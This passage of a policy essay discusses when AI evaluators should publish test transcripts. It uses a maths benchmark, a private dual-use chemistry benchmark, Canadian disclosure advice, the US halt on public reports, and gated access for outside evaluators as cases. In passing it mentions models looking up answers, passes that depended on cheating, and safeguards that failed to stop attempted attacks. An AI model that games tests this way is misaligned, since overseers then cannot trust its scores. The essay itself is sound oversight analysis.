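Evaluators can combine these forms, for example by publishing all the item-level results immediately, giving a few outside readers the full transcripts, and releasing a redacted set when the benchmark is retired.

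### A public mathematics benchmark

Suppose an evaluator has a model attempt each of 500 published mathematics problems five times. The problems and answers are already online, and the transcripts contain no personal data or dangerous instructions. The main remaining drawback of publishing the transcripts is that it would add 2,500 attempted solutions to the web.

This evaluator should publish everything alongside the score, behind a CAPTCHA and with a canary string. Readers could then find wrong answer keys, or a grader that rejects "1/2" because the key has "0.5". If the model had web access, they could also see whether it looked up the answers.

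Deciding whether to publish transcripts is harder when the problems are secret, because full transcripts would reveal the questions and many of the solutions. This concern applies to FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, which Epoch planned in 2025 to add to the hub where it publishes its logs. An evaluator could publish item-level results and the transcripts for a few problems it was willing to retire, and share the remaining transcripts only with approved readers.

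### A government test of chemical weapons knowledge

The DualChem benchmark is close to the opposite case, though it covers chemistry with both harmful and harmless uses and is not specifically a weapons test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI built the 600 questions with the US centre and kept them private. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

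Transcripts from a real weapons test would be more dangerous. A CAPTCHA or canary string wouldn't stop an attacker from reading them, and waiting until the test is retired wouldn't make a recipe for a nerve agent any safer. Redaction could remove the recipe, but a chemist would need to see it to check the grading.

Even item-level results could help an attacker if they showed which model was best at each step. The government could publish the purpose of the test, how experts wrote and checked the questions, the model's settings, and an overall score with its uncertainty. Approved chemists could read the transcripts in a secure room.

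Suppose a model fails 540 of 600 questions, and the chemists read a random sample of 60 failures and find that the model refused to answer in 45 of them. Refusals would then account for roughly 64% to 86% of all failures, so the low score would be poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. The chemists could publish that result without revealing any questions.

The premise that the benefits can outweigh the drawbacks therefore holds easily for publishing the mathematics transcripts in full, but for the chemistry transcripts it holds only for gated access, if at all.

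### Canada's advice on disclosure

ISED favors transparency by default and wants evaluators to disclose more when a system could have a greater impact or pose a greater risk. It proposes that they always explain the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It suggests that they consider withholding datasets with safety-critical information, attack techniques that could help malicious users, and test items that developers might train on.

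It also distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments can get more detail under controls, and the developer may need full details of a vulnerability to fix it.

This is sensible advice, but the exception for test items is broad. Almost every benchmark transcript contains a test item, so an evaluator could follow the guidance and publish hardly any transcripts. ISED doesn't explain how an outsider could challenge a decision to withhold them.

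### The US halt on public reports

The US government has restricted publication much more. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources said that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented a new executive order on AI. Officials were increasingly concerned that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue testing models internally. Gizmodo was summarising Amrith Ramkumar's "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", published in The Wall Street Journal on 9 June 2026, which Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, cites as the source for the pause.

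The halt seems to have lasted, with at least one exception. On 23 July, six weeks after the Journal's report, CAISI published its joint assessment with the UK of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The halt was still in place in early November, and ABC News reported that Congress had started asking about it in August. By early December, no report had appeared that the administration had lifted it. NIST has continued to issue draft guidance on methods, so the restriction appears to apply mainly to findings about particular models.

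The executive order also created a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the framework in August without publishing it. If the pause was meant to last only until then, it should have ended. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in the autumn the administration withheld key documents about the framework from a nonprofit, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit.

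Security is a good reason to withhold the transcript of a successful attack, but a weaker reason to withhold a whole report. The Kimi K3 assessment included scores, error bars and a warning that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, without explaining how to carry one out. In a letter on 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let the centre publish again where possible. He argued in the letter, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), that the centre's published findings help researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe models.

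Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outsider can then find errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, because they have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. This would be a form of gated access to the government's own evaluations.

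### Access and evidence

In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to letting outside evaluators examine their operations. Later that month, the US think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, which asks how to ensure that the results are useful.

If a company announces only that independent experts had access to all 4,000 transcripts of a test, the public learns nothing about the score. The experts may have opened just ten of them, or signed an agreement not to discuss what they found. If the experts instead reported that they had read a random 300 and found six passes that depended on cheating, readers could estimate that such passes made up about 1% to 4% of all attempts.

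Gated access can therefore meet the Brookings objection if readers have enough access to do the work and enough independence to report what they find. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

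Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, because testing only a finished model misses problems that arise earlier in development. Apollo is itself an outside evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

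In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators have full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods and the nature of their access. Evaluators who meet all these conditions may still hesitate to criticise a company that decides whether to invite them back. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes this objection to the Forum's separate standard for independent evaluations.

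The objection is hard to answer as long as companies choose who reads their transcripts, and a legal requirement for outside review does not necessarily solve this. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that will require independent audits of large developers' compliance from 2028, but the developers will commission the audits themselves and will have to publish only summaries.

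The Forum's letter asks companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them share how their conclusions differ. A government institute could choose two teams and give both the same random sample of transcripts, without letting either see the other's findings until both had finished. If one team found six invalid passes and the other found 20, the public would learn that the first count was unreliable without reading any transcripts.
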